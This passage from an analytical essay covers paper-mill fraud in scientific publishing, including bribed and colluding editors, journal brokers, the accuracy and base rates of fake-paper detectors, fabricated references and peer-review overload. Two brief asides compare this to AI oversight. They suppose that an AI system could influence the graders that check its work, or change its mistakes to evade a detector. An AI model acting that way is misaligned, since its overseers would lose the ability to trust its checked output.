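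By these percentages, the journal retracted about 6% of the papers the group handled and less than 0.2% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the team chose most of the group for their high numbers of retractions or PubPeer comments. The journal may also have searched an editor's papers more thoroughly once it suspected that editor, and so found more to retract. But neither point explains why so many of the editors had written retracted papers themselves.

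One group of editors, active between 2020 and 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to each other. *PLOS ONE* lets authors recommend an editor and often struggles to find one, so an author has a good chance of getting the editor they want. The journal has retracted more than half the papers this group accepted, in nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether a commercial mill was involved or the editors were just doing each other favours.

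The team found similar patterns at the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. It flagged 53 editors there for retractions, six of them at more than one journal. In slides for OASPA, an association of open-access publishers, Bishop (2023) similarly reported that Hindawi guest editors whose papers had drawn PubPeer comments handled far more papers than other guest editors, and handled them remarkably quickly.

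At *PLOS ONE*, though, nearly 70% of the retracted papers went through editors the test didn't flag. Some of these editors may have been corrupt on too small a scale for the test to detect. Others were probably honest but could not see what was wrong, and some of the papers may have contained honest mistakes.

### Bribed editors and journals for hire

Some mills pay editors directly. In January 2024 *Science* reported that Wise had found Facebook posts in which Olive Academic advertised for journal editors willing to accept papers for money. A summary by George Washington University, *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*, mentions payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on. Research Professional News reports that the investigation identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals. One publisher replied that its code of conduct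 forbade unauthorised payments and required editors to report any offer. These rules are unlikely to deter an editor who has decided to take the money, and the publisher may have no way of learning about an offer unless the editor reports it.

A mill with several cooperative editors can promise its customers publication. Richardson and colleagues studied one business that openly does so, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA). They call it a broker because it connects the people who produce papers with journals that will publish them. In archived copies of ARDA's website, they found 14 journals listed in January 2018, 86 in March 2024, and 188 different journals over the whole period.

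ARDA changed its list as databases deindexed journals. Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020. It removed 147 of the 27,197 journals it indexed that year, so the removal rate for ARDA's journals was about sixty times as high. In May 2021 ARDA took down a group of journals that Scopus had removed in 2020 or 2021, and it later listed new ones, so it could go on selling places.

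Some of the listed journals may have had no agreement with ARDA. A broker could submit papers to journals that accept almost anything and advertise acceptance as guaranteed. But 17 of the 188 listed journals were suspected of being hijacked, which Richardson and colleagues define as once-legitimate journals whose editing a mill has completely taken over. The term also covers counterfeits that copy a real journal's title and serial number. In both cases the mill runs the journal, so no independent person decides what it publishes.

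Many of the papers in ARDA's journals were so clearly off topic that an editor could have noticed from the titles alone. One journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts, and a special education journal published one on detecting malware. In the five journals that the team inspected fully, between 34.0% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

### The publishers' incentives

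A publisher that charges authors for each published article earns nothing from submissions it rejects, but it still has to pay staff to handle them. Careful checking therefore costs money and reduces income by leading to more rejections. A journal funded by subscriptions gains less from accepting one more paper because its subscribers have already paid.

Bishop's blog, deevybee (2023), describes special issues as a lucrative source of income for Hindawi that was easy for corrupt guest editors to exploit. The three-month pause cost Wiley roughly $3 million a month. Wise told Times Higher Education that a tenfold rise in a journal's output should worry a publisher, but that publishers want such growth because "it is their business model". He accepted that a journal could expand safely if it hired enough staff and reviewers. He also pointed out that nobody can compel a journal to investigate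 suspected fraud.

Publishers reply that they are victims too. Wiley's Liz Ferguson said in 2022 that the attacks "are sophisticated and appear to be coordinated". Another Wiley executive, quoted by Heathers in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, blamed "fraudulent outside editors" for subverting the company's processes. STM (2026), the publishers' trade association, argues that the people behind large-scale fraud exploit the pressure on academics to publish. Universities and hospitals create much of that pressure. In its defense, Wiley also gave up revenue to stop the special issues, shared its findings with competitors and publicly thanked Bishop and Wise.

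The losses support part of this reply, because no publisher would knowingly choose to lose 23 journals and so much money. But the fees arrived as soon as papers were accepted, while the losses came later and only because people discovered the fraud. A manager judged on this year's growth could reasonably, and without bad intent, have put off asking why a journal was growing so fast. That fits the long delay between the public warnings and the first mass retraction.

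But fees can't be the whole explanation. Mills also got fake papers into Seifert's journal, a subscription title, and *PLOS ONE* charges authors but belongs to a non-profit. Fees probably mattered most at Hindawi because they gave the company a reason to hand so many decisions to people it had barely checked.

### Would more reviewers have helped?

An obvious response to bad papers is to require more reviews of each one. A simple model shows why this has a limit. Suppose a fraction *c* of fake papers go to an editor who is working with the mill, and that each honest reviewer of the remaining papers has a probability *q* of spotting a fake. If one objection is enough to stop a paper, then with *n* reviewers the share of fakes that get through is

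*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *c* is 30%, roughly the flagged editors' share of retractions at *PLOS ONE*, and *q* is 50%, which is only a guess, then two reviewers would let through 47.5% of fakes, four about 34%, and ten just over 30%. Adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 30%, because a corrupt editor can choose all of them or ignore what they write. In a special issue run entirely by a mill, *c* is 100% and extra reviewers make no difference.

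The model overestimates honest reviewers because it treats their mistakes as independent, when a convincing fake figure may fool all of them for the same reason. If reviewers share mistakes in this way, known as correlated errors, their agreement adds little evidence. Asking for more reviews could also bring in more fake reviewers, because editors who run out of people they trust may turn to reviewers that authors suggest, as happened at Seifert's journal.

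More review by independent, competent people would still have stopped many papers, including those with visible nonsense. But Hindawi had no reliable way to know who its reviewers and guest editors were or whether they were working together. The same limit applies to AI oversight if the system that produces the work can influence the people or automated graders that check it. Adding graders would not help if the system could influence them too.

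A reviewer who sees one manuscript has little chance of detecting a ring, however carefully they read. Hindawi's investigators found the rings only when they compared reviewer activity across many journals, using records the company already had.

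## How well do automatic detectors find fake papers?

Software can check one manuscript against millions of published papers, which no reviewer could do. Publishers and independent researchers have built detectors that look for copied text, reused images, impossible experiments and familiar phrasing. Each can miss fakes or flag genuine papers. False alarms deserve as much attention as missed fakes because most papers are genuine, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

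### Copied text and reused images

The oldest detectors search published work for strings of words that also appear in the manuscript, so they catch copying but not fabrication. A mill can get past them by writing a paper from a template or rewording an old one.

Some producers reword text with software that swaps words for synonyms, even inside technical terms. That is probably how "breast" became "bosom" in the Hindawi cancer paper. Investigators call the results "tortured phrases", a term Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov introduced in 2021. A program can search for known examples in seconds, and a match is strong evidence that somebody disguised copied text, because no cancer specialist would write "bosom tumor". But the search finds only phrases that readers have already noticed, and a modern language model can reword a passage without producing tortured phrases.

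In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) searched by eye for duplicated images in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, laboratory images in which dark bands show the proteins in a sample. In 782 papers (3.8%), the same image or part of an image was presented as the result of different experiments.

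Of these papers, 230 contained a simple repeat of an image, which could easily be a mistake in assembling the figure. Another 356 contained a copy that had been shifted, rotated or flipped, and 196 contained one that had been altered, for instance by copying a single band within a blot. Those changes are harder to make by accident. The 3.8% is still not an estimate of mill output, because Bik and colleagues compared images only within each paper, and a mill may use an image once in each of several papers by unrelated authors.

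The duplication rate was 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected images before publication, and 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Bik and colleagues credit the inspections for the lower rate, though duplication was also rarer in high-impact journals overall. Later surveys of other fields have found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports image problems in 40% of animal studies of one kind of brain haemorrhage, and cites rates between 6.1% and more than 25% for individual journals.

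Nobody can compare every new figure with the whole literature by eye, and for years software couldn't do it well either. In a reply to reviewers that The BMJ (2022) published, researchers studying paper mills wrote that no program could yet reliably find recycled images. Some experts also feared that automated checks would produce too many false positives. One earlier project had searched 2.7 million figures, but it compared each only with others by the same first and last authors, so it would have missed an image that a mill sold to unrelated authors.

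Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, removed that restriction. Their program extracts the figures from a collection of papers, cuts them into separate panels, and converts each panel into numbers that stay nearly the same if somebody crops, mirrors or recolours the image. Panels with similar numbers are candidate matches, and the program links the papers that contain them. The team tested it on 4,869 papers, including 121 suspected mill products, and reports that it found and grouped papers that shared figures.

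Publishers have begun to buy tools that detect duplicated images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes the American Society for Microbiology's adoption of one, and notes that mills now also use AI-generated figures. Image matching won't catch these figures if a mill generates a new one for every paper.

### Impossible gene sequences

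A paper on a human gene usually lists the short genetic sequences used in the experiments, as strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Anyone can look up a sequence in a public database and see which gene it matches. If it matches a different gene from the one it supposedly targets, the experiment could not have worked as described. The faulty control sequences that Byrne and Labbé noticed in 2017 were an early example.

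This check doesn't depend on the author's country or on resemblance to earlier fakes. But it applies only to papers that list sequences, and honest researchers also make copying errors. A mill can avoid detection by copying sequences from a correct paper, which is much easier than doing the experiment.

### A classifier trained on retracted papers

A text classifier can screen almost any paper because it needs only text. The most ambitious one for mill papers is the cancer classifier mentioned earlier in connection with the growth of fraud and the sale of citations. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) built it on the theory that mills reuse templates even in titles and abstracts. They started with BERT, a language model that developers can train to sort text into categories.

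For examples of fakes, they used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to mills. They needed an equal number of genuine papers, known as controls, but a random sample of cancer research would have included undetected fakes. So they chose papers that they had reason to trust:

- About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions in cancer research.
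- Another third came from *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, by authors in other countries.
- Highly cited papers from Taiwan supplied 600, because Taiwan is mainly Mandarin-speaking but had only one recorded mill retraction.
- The last 101 were by authors at Chinese institutions, all in the same four journals.

The team removed any control that had drawn a complaint on PubPeer. It used 70% of the papers for training and 17.5% for tuning, and kept the rest for an internal test. The classifier scores each sentence of a title and abstract and averages the scores. The team set the flagging threshold high enough to limit false alarms.

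For an external test, the team took 3,094 suspected mill papers from lists compiled by people who investigate image fraud, and added 3,100 new controls.

| Test | Mill papers flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| External | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

A detector's sensitivity is the share of fake papers it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers it does not flag. Sensitivity was 87% in both tests, and specificity was 96% in the first and 99% in the second.

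Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The classifier flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. Rates varied by subject, from 22% for stomach cancer to less than 2% for epidemiology. They also varied by journal. The classifier flagged about two-thirds of the cancer papers in the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and more than 10% of the 2022 papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. Scancar and colleagues stress that a flag means only that a paper resembles retracted mill papers and is not an accusation of misconduct.

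### Are the controls a fair comparison?

The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Mills may well sell far more papers in China, where hospital doctors have strong reasons to buy them. But the retracted papers used for training came largely from Chinese institutions. Only 101 of the 2,202 controls did, and those were in elite journals. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising the usual style and subjects of Chinese hospital research. 许 reported that Adam Day of Clear Skies has questioned how many genuine papers this classifier flags.

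Other classifiers could have used a similar shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news on which a classifier reached 99.1% accuracy. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a program could do about as well by searching for the news agency's name.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a similar flaw in tests of software that detects AI-written scientific text. In some test collections, the human texts kept the line breaks from their original PDFs, while the AI texts had none. Changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of one detector's correct decisions. Scancar and colleagues removed journal formatting from their abstracts, so line breaks are unlikely to explain their results, but they could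 not remove an author's habits of English or choice of subject in the same way.

The external test doesn't settle the matter, because its controls again came from the three Nordic countries and the four elite journals. It also left out the Taiwanese papers, which may have made it easier than the internal test and could explain why the false-alarm rate fell from 4.4% to 0.9%. If all twelve false alarms in the internal test were Taiwanese or Chinese papers, the rate for that group would have been around 14%. Scancar and colleagues considered the false alarms too few to show any pattern.

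Scancar and colleagues defend the classifier by noting that it flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls across the two tests. They add that papers from China made up 90% of the fakes it missed but only 47% of all papers tested. If it simply flagged Chinese writing, one might expect it to miss few Chinese fakes.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. The 47% covers mill papers and controls together, in about equal numbers. Few of the controls were Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. The classifier therefore missed Chinese fakes about as often as other fakes, but that doesn't show how often it flags genuine Chinese papers. The small number of false alarms is also weak evidence, because the controls included hardly any genuine Chinese papers that could have been wrongly flagged.

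Other results support the classifier better. It left 64% of Chinese cancer papers unflagged, so it detects more than their origin. The team also ran it on 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or doubtful cell lines. It flagged 72%, twice the rate for Chinese cancer papers as a whole, although it was not given any information about those errors. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since mills and honest laboratories write about the same fashionable genes.

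A better test would run the classifier on several hundred ordinary papers from Chinese hospitals that someone had confirmed were genuine by inspecting the raw data. The share it flagged would be the missing false-alarm rate. Scancar and colleagues themselves suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers.

### How many flags are right?

The chance that a flagged paper is fake depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, the share of fakes among all the papers screened. An editor therefore can't work it out from the published accuracy figures alone, even if they are correct. Day has estimated that mills produced up to 2% of all papers published in 2022 and closer to 3% in biology and medicine, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

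Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions and 3% of them are fake. At a sensitivity of 87%, the classifier flags 26 of the 30 fakes. At the internal test's false-alarm rate of 4.4%, it also wrongly flags 42 of the 970 genuine papers, so only 26 of its 68 flags (38%) are correct. At the external test's rate of 0.9%, it wrongly flags 8 genuine papers, so 26 of its 34 flags (76%) are correct.

The same calculation for other base rates gives the following shares of correct flags.

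| Share of submissions that are fake | Flags that are right, internal false-alarm rate | Flags that are right, external false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of papers are fake, about 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. With the same software, that share would be much higher at a journal that few mills target. GIJN reports an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers in which the share of suspect papers ranged from 2% to 46% across journals, so one threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

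GIJN also reports that Wiley's detection tool flags up to one in seven submissions. At that rate, it would flag about 143 of every 1,000. If 30 of the 1,000 were fake and the tool caught them all, about 21% of its flags would be correct. Fakes are probably more common among submissions than among published papers, which would raise that percentage, but editors would still have to clear many honest authors.

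A second detector can help. If one flag has a 38% chance of being right, a flag from another equally accurate detector would raise the chance to about 92%, provided their mistakes are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same retracted papers would not make independent mistakes, because they would tend to flag the same genuine papers. A wrong gene sequence or a reused image is better supporting evidence because it has little to do with how the paper is written.

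Three journals are trying out the cancer classifier on submissions. Their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone, but they look more closely at flagged papers. This limits the harm to honest authors, but someone still has to check each flagged paper.

### Estimating the number of fakes

A flagged share is not an estimate of how many papers are fake, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed fakes. Let *f* be the flagged share, *s* the sensitivity, *a* the false-alarm rate and *p* the true share of fakes. The flags consist of detected fakes and false alarms, so

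*f* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning with a much simpler detector in *Fake publications in biomedical science*. The detector ignores a paper's scientific content. It adds one point each for a private email address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with few publications, and a country with at least 20 mill retractions, and subtracts points for features such as affiliation with a large research institution. It flags papers with more than two points.

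The rule flagged 94% of 400 known fakes and 11.5% of 400 presumably genuine papers. It also flagged 16.3% of 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023. The corrected estimate is therefore

(0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 5.8%,

and about a third of the flags are right. Sabel and colleagues multiply the 5.8% by the 1.86 million biomedical papers published that year and arrive at about 107,800 fakes.

A Chinese mill offered to pay Bernhard Sabel, a journal editor, to publish its papers. He played along and asked for examples of its work. The mill sent a list of 98 published papers, and the team's indicators flagged 96 of them.

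The estimate also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the share of honest papers that the rule flags. Sabel and colleagues took their controls from 2000 and 2010, when mills were less active. Authors in the countries that the rule penalises also published fewer papers then, so the rule may flag more honest papers today. A false-alarm rate of 13% would lower the estimate to 4.1%, and one of 16.3% would reduce it to zero. With a sample of 1,000 papers, the margin of error on the flagged share alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

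Sabel and colleagues' detector flags a paper by an honest doctor at a small Indian hospital who uses a private email address, whatever the paper contains. They report flagging 54.2% of Indian papers and 0.4% of American ones. But a mill can avoid the point for a private address by obtaining or inventing an institutional one.

The same correction changes the cancer classifier's flagged share from 9.87% to 6.7% with the internal test's error rates, or to 10.4% with the external test's. Neither test's false-alarm rate can hold for every group of papers. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so its false-alarm rate for those years can't have been much above 1%. By similar reasoning, the rate for American papers can't be much above 2%.

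The flags don't limit the possible false-alarm rate as tightly for China, which accounts for 68% of them. The classifier flags 36% of Chinese cancer papers. If its false-alarm rate for those papers is 5%, this implies that about 37% are fake. If the rate is 30%, about 10% are. Until somebody measures that rate, the classifier provides better evidence that mills are a serious problem in cancer research than it does for the exact number of fakes.

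### Learning from fraud already caught

The 87% sensitivity was also measured only on fakes that investigators or publishers had already found. Most of the retracted papers used for training appeared between 2013 and 2023, and the largest group came from Wiley's Hindawi journals. A mill that escaped notice may have written papers unlike these, and the classifier would then catch fewer of them.

This would raise the estimate of fakes. If the classifier catches only half of all mill papers, the external test's false-alarm rate implies that 18% of cancer papers are fake, compared with 10.4% before. The two main uncertainties therefore affect the estimate in opposite directions, and better performance on the same lists of known fakes wouldn't resolve either of them.

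The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers had begun to stop the mills, mills had switched to new templates with the help of AI, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. The count could fall whether publishers were stopping the mills or the mills were evading the detector. Anyone who trains an automated grader on AI mistakes that people have already noticed faces the same problem, since a fall in detected mistakes could mean that the AI has improved or that its mistakes have changed.

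Retraining the classifier on newer fakes would help, but someone would first have to catch them by other means. The team has not released the classifier or its code, and the journals testing it don't tell authors when it flags their papers. Mills with a copy could revise each abstract until it passed. Secrecy makes that harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from running the classifier on papers they know to be genuine, which is the test it most needs.

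### Checking whether references exist

Some checks have a clear right answer, such as whether a cited paper exists, which can be looked up in large public databases. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of such references by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues.

The team examined 2,471,758 papers from an open collection of biomedical research, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identification number, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Most of the others cited websites, books and reports that PubMed doesn't list.

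CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how the software retrieved the record for each reference's number and compared it with the details the authors had given. If the two differed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and then searched for the cited work in four databases, including Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained the work. If the work existed but the reference gave the wrong number, the team recorded an ordinary error.

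The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper had 18 fake references out of 30, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

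That is a tenfold increase. The widely quoted twelvefold increase is in the number of fabricated references, rather than the number of papers that contain them. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025, according to the passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *The rise in fabricated citations* (2026).

CIDRAP gives the system's precision, the share of its findings that are right, as 91%. This is remarkable when only about one in 24,000 of the checked references was fabricated. If the 91% applies to the final count, around 360 of the 4,046 findings were false alarms, or roughly four for every million references checked. At 0.9%, the lower of the cancer classifier's false-alarm rates, a detector would have produced more than 800,000 false alarms on the same references.

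The true number of fabricated references is probably higher, because the audit excluded references without a PubMed number, and a reference to a nonexistent paper is less likely to have one. But a fabricated reference is poor evidence of a paper mill. A careless researcher may have done real experiments and let a chatbot write the bibliography. A mill can cite real papers throughout, and it could run the same check before submitting and replace any references that failed. The audit found fabricated references in about 0.1% of papers, far below Day's 3% estimate for mill papers in biology and medicine.

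Even so, the check takes little effort and its results are easy to confirm, so why so many of these papers reached print needs explaining. Topaz and his colleagues knew of no earlier systematic audit of references across biomedicine. One likely reason is that journals had little need to audit references until recently. The sharpest rise in fabricated references began only in mid-2024. A journal that published 300 papers a year would have printed one with a fabricated reference about every nine years at the 2023 rate, but about one a year at the early 2026 rate.

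Matching references to real papers is also difficult. Authors abbreviate titles and miscopy numbers, so a crude program would flag many real references, and Retraction Watch notes that the team used AI to tell these from fabrications. It also wasn't clear who was supposed to check the references, and few reviewers would look up every item in a bibliography. In a commentary published with the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara put the responsibility on authors, who must answer for everything in a manuscript, "including the references". That rule is reasonable, but it relies on the same people who had already failed to check.

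## Why does cheap writing weaken review even without fraud?

Even if a detector caught every fake paper, reviewers would still have to check all the genuine ones. An honest scientist who uses AI to write two papers in the time one used to take breaks no rules, but gives reviewers twice as many papers to check. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose 26.8% in a year, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026). Several researchers have built mathematical models of what happens to review when papers become easier to write. Most of these models leave out fraud and assume only that authors, reviewers and readers respond sensibly to their own incentives.

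### The same reviewers, more papers

If a journal receives *k* times as many submissions and its reviewers have the same number of hours, each paper gets 1/*k* as much reviewing time. Reviewers with 600 hours a month can spend six hours on each paper if there are 100, but only two if there are 300.

The journal could keep each review as careful as before but get fewer reviews per paper. Averaging *n* independent reviews divides their random error by √*n*, so dividing the number of reviews per paper by *k* multiplies the error in the average score by √*k*. If submissions quadrupled and the total number of reviews stayed the same, that error would double.

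Reviewers could also hurry when they have more papers to read. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models a reviewer who can either read carefully or judge by proxies. Proxies save some time on every paper, so the total time saved grows with the number of papers, but the reviewer's reward for accuracy stays fixed. Above a certain load, a self-interested reviewer switches to proxies. This result depends on the fixed reward, because a reviewer who cared equally about getting each paper right would have more reason to be careful as the number of papers grew.

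The 1/*k* calculation also assumes that nobody recruits more reviewers. Most reviewers are authors too, so a field that grows by attracting people gains reviewers as it gains papers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23.0% of 882 papers in 2021 (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Submissions had grown more than fivefold by 2021, but the conference had expanded its pool to more than 8,000 reviewers.

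The decisions were no less consistent than before, but they had never been very consistent. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Growth in submissions may be harder to absorb when it comes from easier writing, because it adds papers per author without adding people who can review them.

### Why authors hold papers back

Journals also rely on authors not to send them everything. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model how this restraint depends on the accuracy of review. Their model has one selective journal, and a second journal that publishes everything else. It uses these quantities:

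- *θ* is a manuscript's true quality. Across all manuscripts it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- *X* is the author's private sense of that quality. It equals *θ* plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*X*</sub>, the author noise.
- *Y* is the review score. It equals *θ* plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*Y*</sub>, the review noise.
- *S* is the journal's capacity, as a share of all manuscripts written.
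- *v* is the extra reward for publishing in the selective journal, and *c* is the cost of submitting to it, including the delay before the author can publish elsewhere.

Authors submit if their private sense of quality is at least *x*<sub>0</sub>, and the journal accepts papers that score at least *y*<sub>0</sub>. Two conditions determine these cutoffs. The first is that an author exactly at the cutoff breaks even:

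P(*Y* ≥ *y*<sub>0</sub>, given *X* = *x*<sub>0</sub>) = *c* / *v*.

The second is that the journal fills its places:

P(*X* ≥ *x*<sub>0</sub> and *Y* ≥ *y*<sub>0</sub>) = *S*.

Suppose the journal has room for 20% of manuscripts, the reward is five times the cost, and both kinds of noise equal 1. An author at the cutoff needs a 20% chance of acceptance to break even, because the reward for one acceptance equals the cost of five submissions. The solution is *x*<sub>0</sub> = −0.16 and *y*<sub>0</sub> = 0.95.

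To check the first condition, take an author whose private sense of quality is −0.16. At this level of author noise, the best estimate of the paper's true quality is half that, −0.08. Review scores for such papers vary around −0.08 with a standard deviation of 1.22. A score of 0.95 is 0.84 standard deviations higher, and a fifth of the papers reach it. The 54.6% of authors whose private sense of quality is at least −0.16 submit, and the journal fills its places by accepting 37% of those submissions.

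If review noise rises from 1 to 2, the share of authors who submit rises to 65.5%. Strong papers become less likely to get good scores, which would leave places empty if nothing else changed. The journal must adjust its cutoff to fill them, and this raises the chances of authors who were previously just breaking even, so more authors find it worth submitting.

Reviewers now have 20% more papers to read, but the journal publishes the same number as before. In this example, the average quality of published papers falls from 1.07 to 0.79. A journal that always picked the best 20% would average 1.40. Bergstrom and Gross point out that noisier review doesn't always harm readers, because the extra submissions can include good papers that their authors had underrated.

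The model can represent easier writing as authors producing more manuscripts or as each submission taking them less effort. The following figures come from solving the same two equations with the number of places held constant.

| Change from the first example | Submissions per 100 manuscripts originally written |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Review noise doubles | 66 |
| Authors write twice as many manuscripts | 62 |
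| Submitting costs half as much | 74 |
| Twice as many manuscripts at half the cost | 94 |

Doubling the number of manuscripts has a surprisingly small effect, because more authors hold back when more are competing for the same places. Authors who submit don't lose out on average, so their total effort can't exceed the total value of the places. If there are 20 places, each worth the effort of five submissions, the journal can't receive more than 100 submissions, however many manuscripts exist. Halving the effort per submission raises that limit to 200.

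AI doesn't necessarily halve the burden of submitting, though. It can reformat a paper or draft a cover letter in minutes, but an author whose paper is rejected has still lost months. That delay may be the main remaining restraint on submissions. Some economists would add a limit on submissions per author. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) studies such limits, which force authors to choose their best work.

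Having many journals weakens the restraint further, because a rejected author can try another one, and each attempt needs new reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross consider the extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally prestigious journals. Only the best papers are submitted, exactly as many as the journals have room for, and their authors resubmit until a journal accepts them. The only effect of reviewing in this case is to discourage everyone else from submitting.

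Real authors know much less than that. Before NeurIPS 2021 announced its decisions, the organisers asked authors to predict their chances. The median prediction was about 70%, but the acceptance rate was about 26%. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected had given the rejected one the higher chance about a third of the time. Accurate forecasters would have been right on average, even though the survey covered only people who had submitted, who would be expected to be confident. An author who expects a 70% chance and needs only 20% will submit whether or not review is accurate, so self-restraint may already be weaker than the model assumes.

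### When more submissions make review noisier

Bergstrom and Gross next let the review noise, fixed until now, rise with the number of submissions. They reason that when submissions increase, editors either give their best reviewers more work or turn to less qualified ones. This creates a feedback loop in which extra submissions make review noisier, which attracts more submissions.

In one illustration, they set the noise in review to *σ*<sub>*Y*</sub> = 0.25 + √*L*, where *L* is the share of manuscripts under review. With the other values unchanged, about 54% of authors submit. If the cost of submitting halves, the share rises to 76%. It would have risen to 74% if the noise had stayed at its original level, so most of the rise comes directly from the lower cost, and the feedback loop adds only about two percentage points. The loop also prolongs temporary shocks, because a surge of submissions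 makes review noisier, and the noise attracts more submissions after the surge passes.

If noise increased steeply enough with load, the process could continue until every author submitted every manuscript. Bergstrom and Gross consider this unlikely under reasonable settings, and told UW News that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse". They expect more problems to appear as the strain increases.

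ICLR, another machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, which allows a partial test. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) estimated the noise in papers' average scores from 2017 to 2025, while the number of papers grew from 489 to 11,513. The noise grew by about a fifth, whereas it would have grown almost fivefold if the total number of reviews had stayed fixed. The paper's fitted curve implies that doubling submissions adds about 4% to the noise.

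Tang and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because ICLR also increased the average number of reviews per paper from about three to about four. The spread of reviewers' scores for the same paper grew by 38%. Still, the measured effect is far smaller than the one in their simulations, where halving the number of papers under review cuts the noise by a factor of 256. They chose that value to illustrate a mechanism, and the simulations shouldn't be read as forecasts.

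*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion from later scores. It defines noise as the variance among reviews of one paper divided by the variance between papers. Noise in the first round of reviews rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, as the number of reviewed papers grew eightfold. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 1/(1 + noise), so it fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In simulations, the chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth by quality rose from about one in eight in 2023 to about one in four in 2027.

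At least up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, so the data don't support the obvious explanation that overloaded reviewers were giving erratic scores. Scores for different papers had moved closer together, with fewer high scores and more just above or below the acceptance cutoff. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether a growing share of papers were mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

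In 2027 submissions more than doubled. By early November, papers had an average of 3.09 reviews, down from about four, and the conference had also switched to a coarser rating scale. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's loss of accuracy to these two changes. Reviews per paper fell, as the 1/*k* calculation predicts, but by much less than submissions grew.

These figures can be roughly converted to the scale of Bergstrom and Gross's model by dividing the noise by the number of reviews per paper and taking the square root. This gives a review noise of about 0.85 for 2023 and 1.17 for 2027. The assumed starting value of 1 looks realistic, but a rise to 2 is larger than anything seen at ICLR in those years. In the worked example, going from 0.85 to 1.17 would raise the share of authors who submit by about four percentage points.

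All this evidence is about how reviewing load affects noise in review. The reverse effect, in which noisier review attracts more submissions, is a theoretical result. The ICLR data can't confirm it because submissions there grew for many other reasons.

### Effort as a signal of quality

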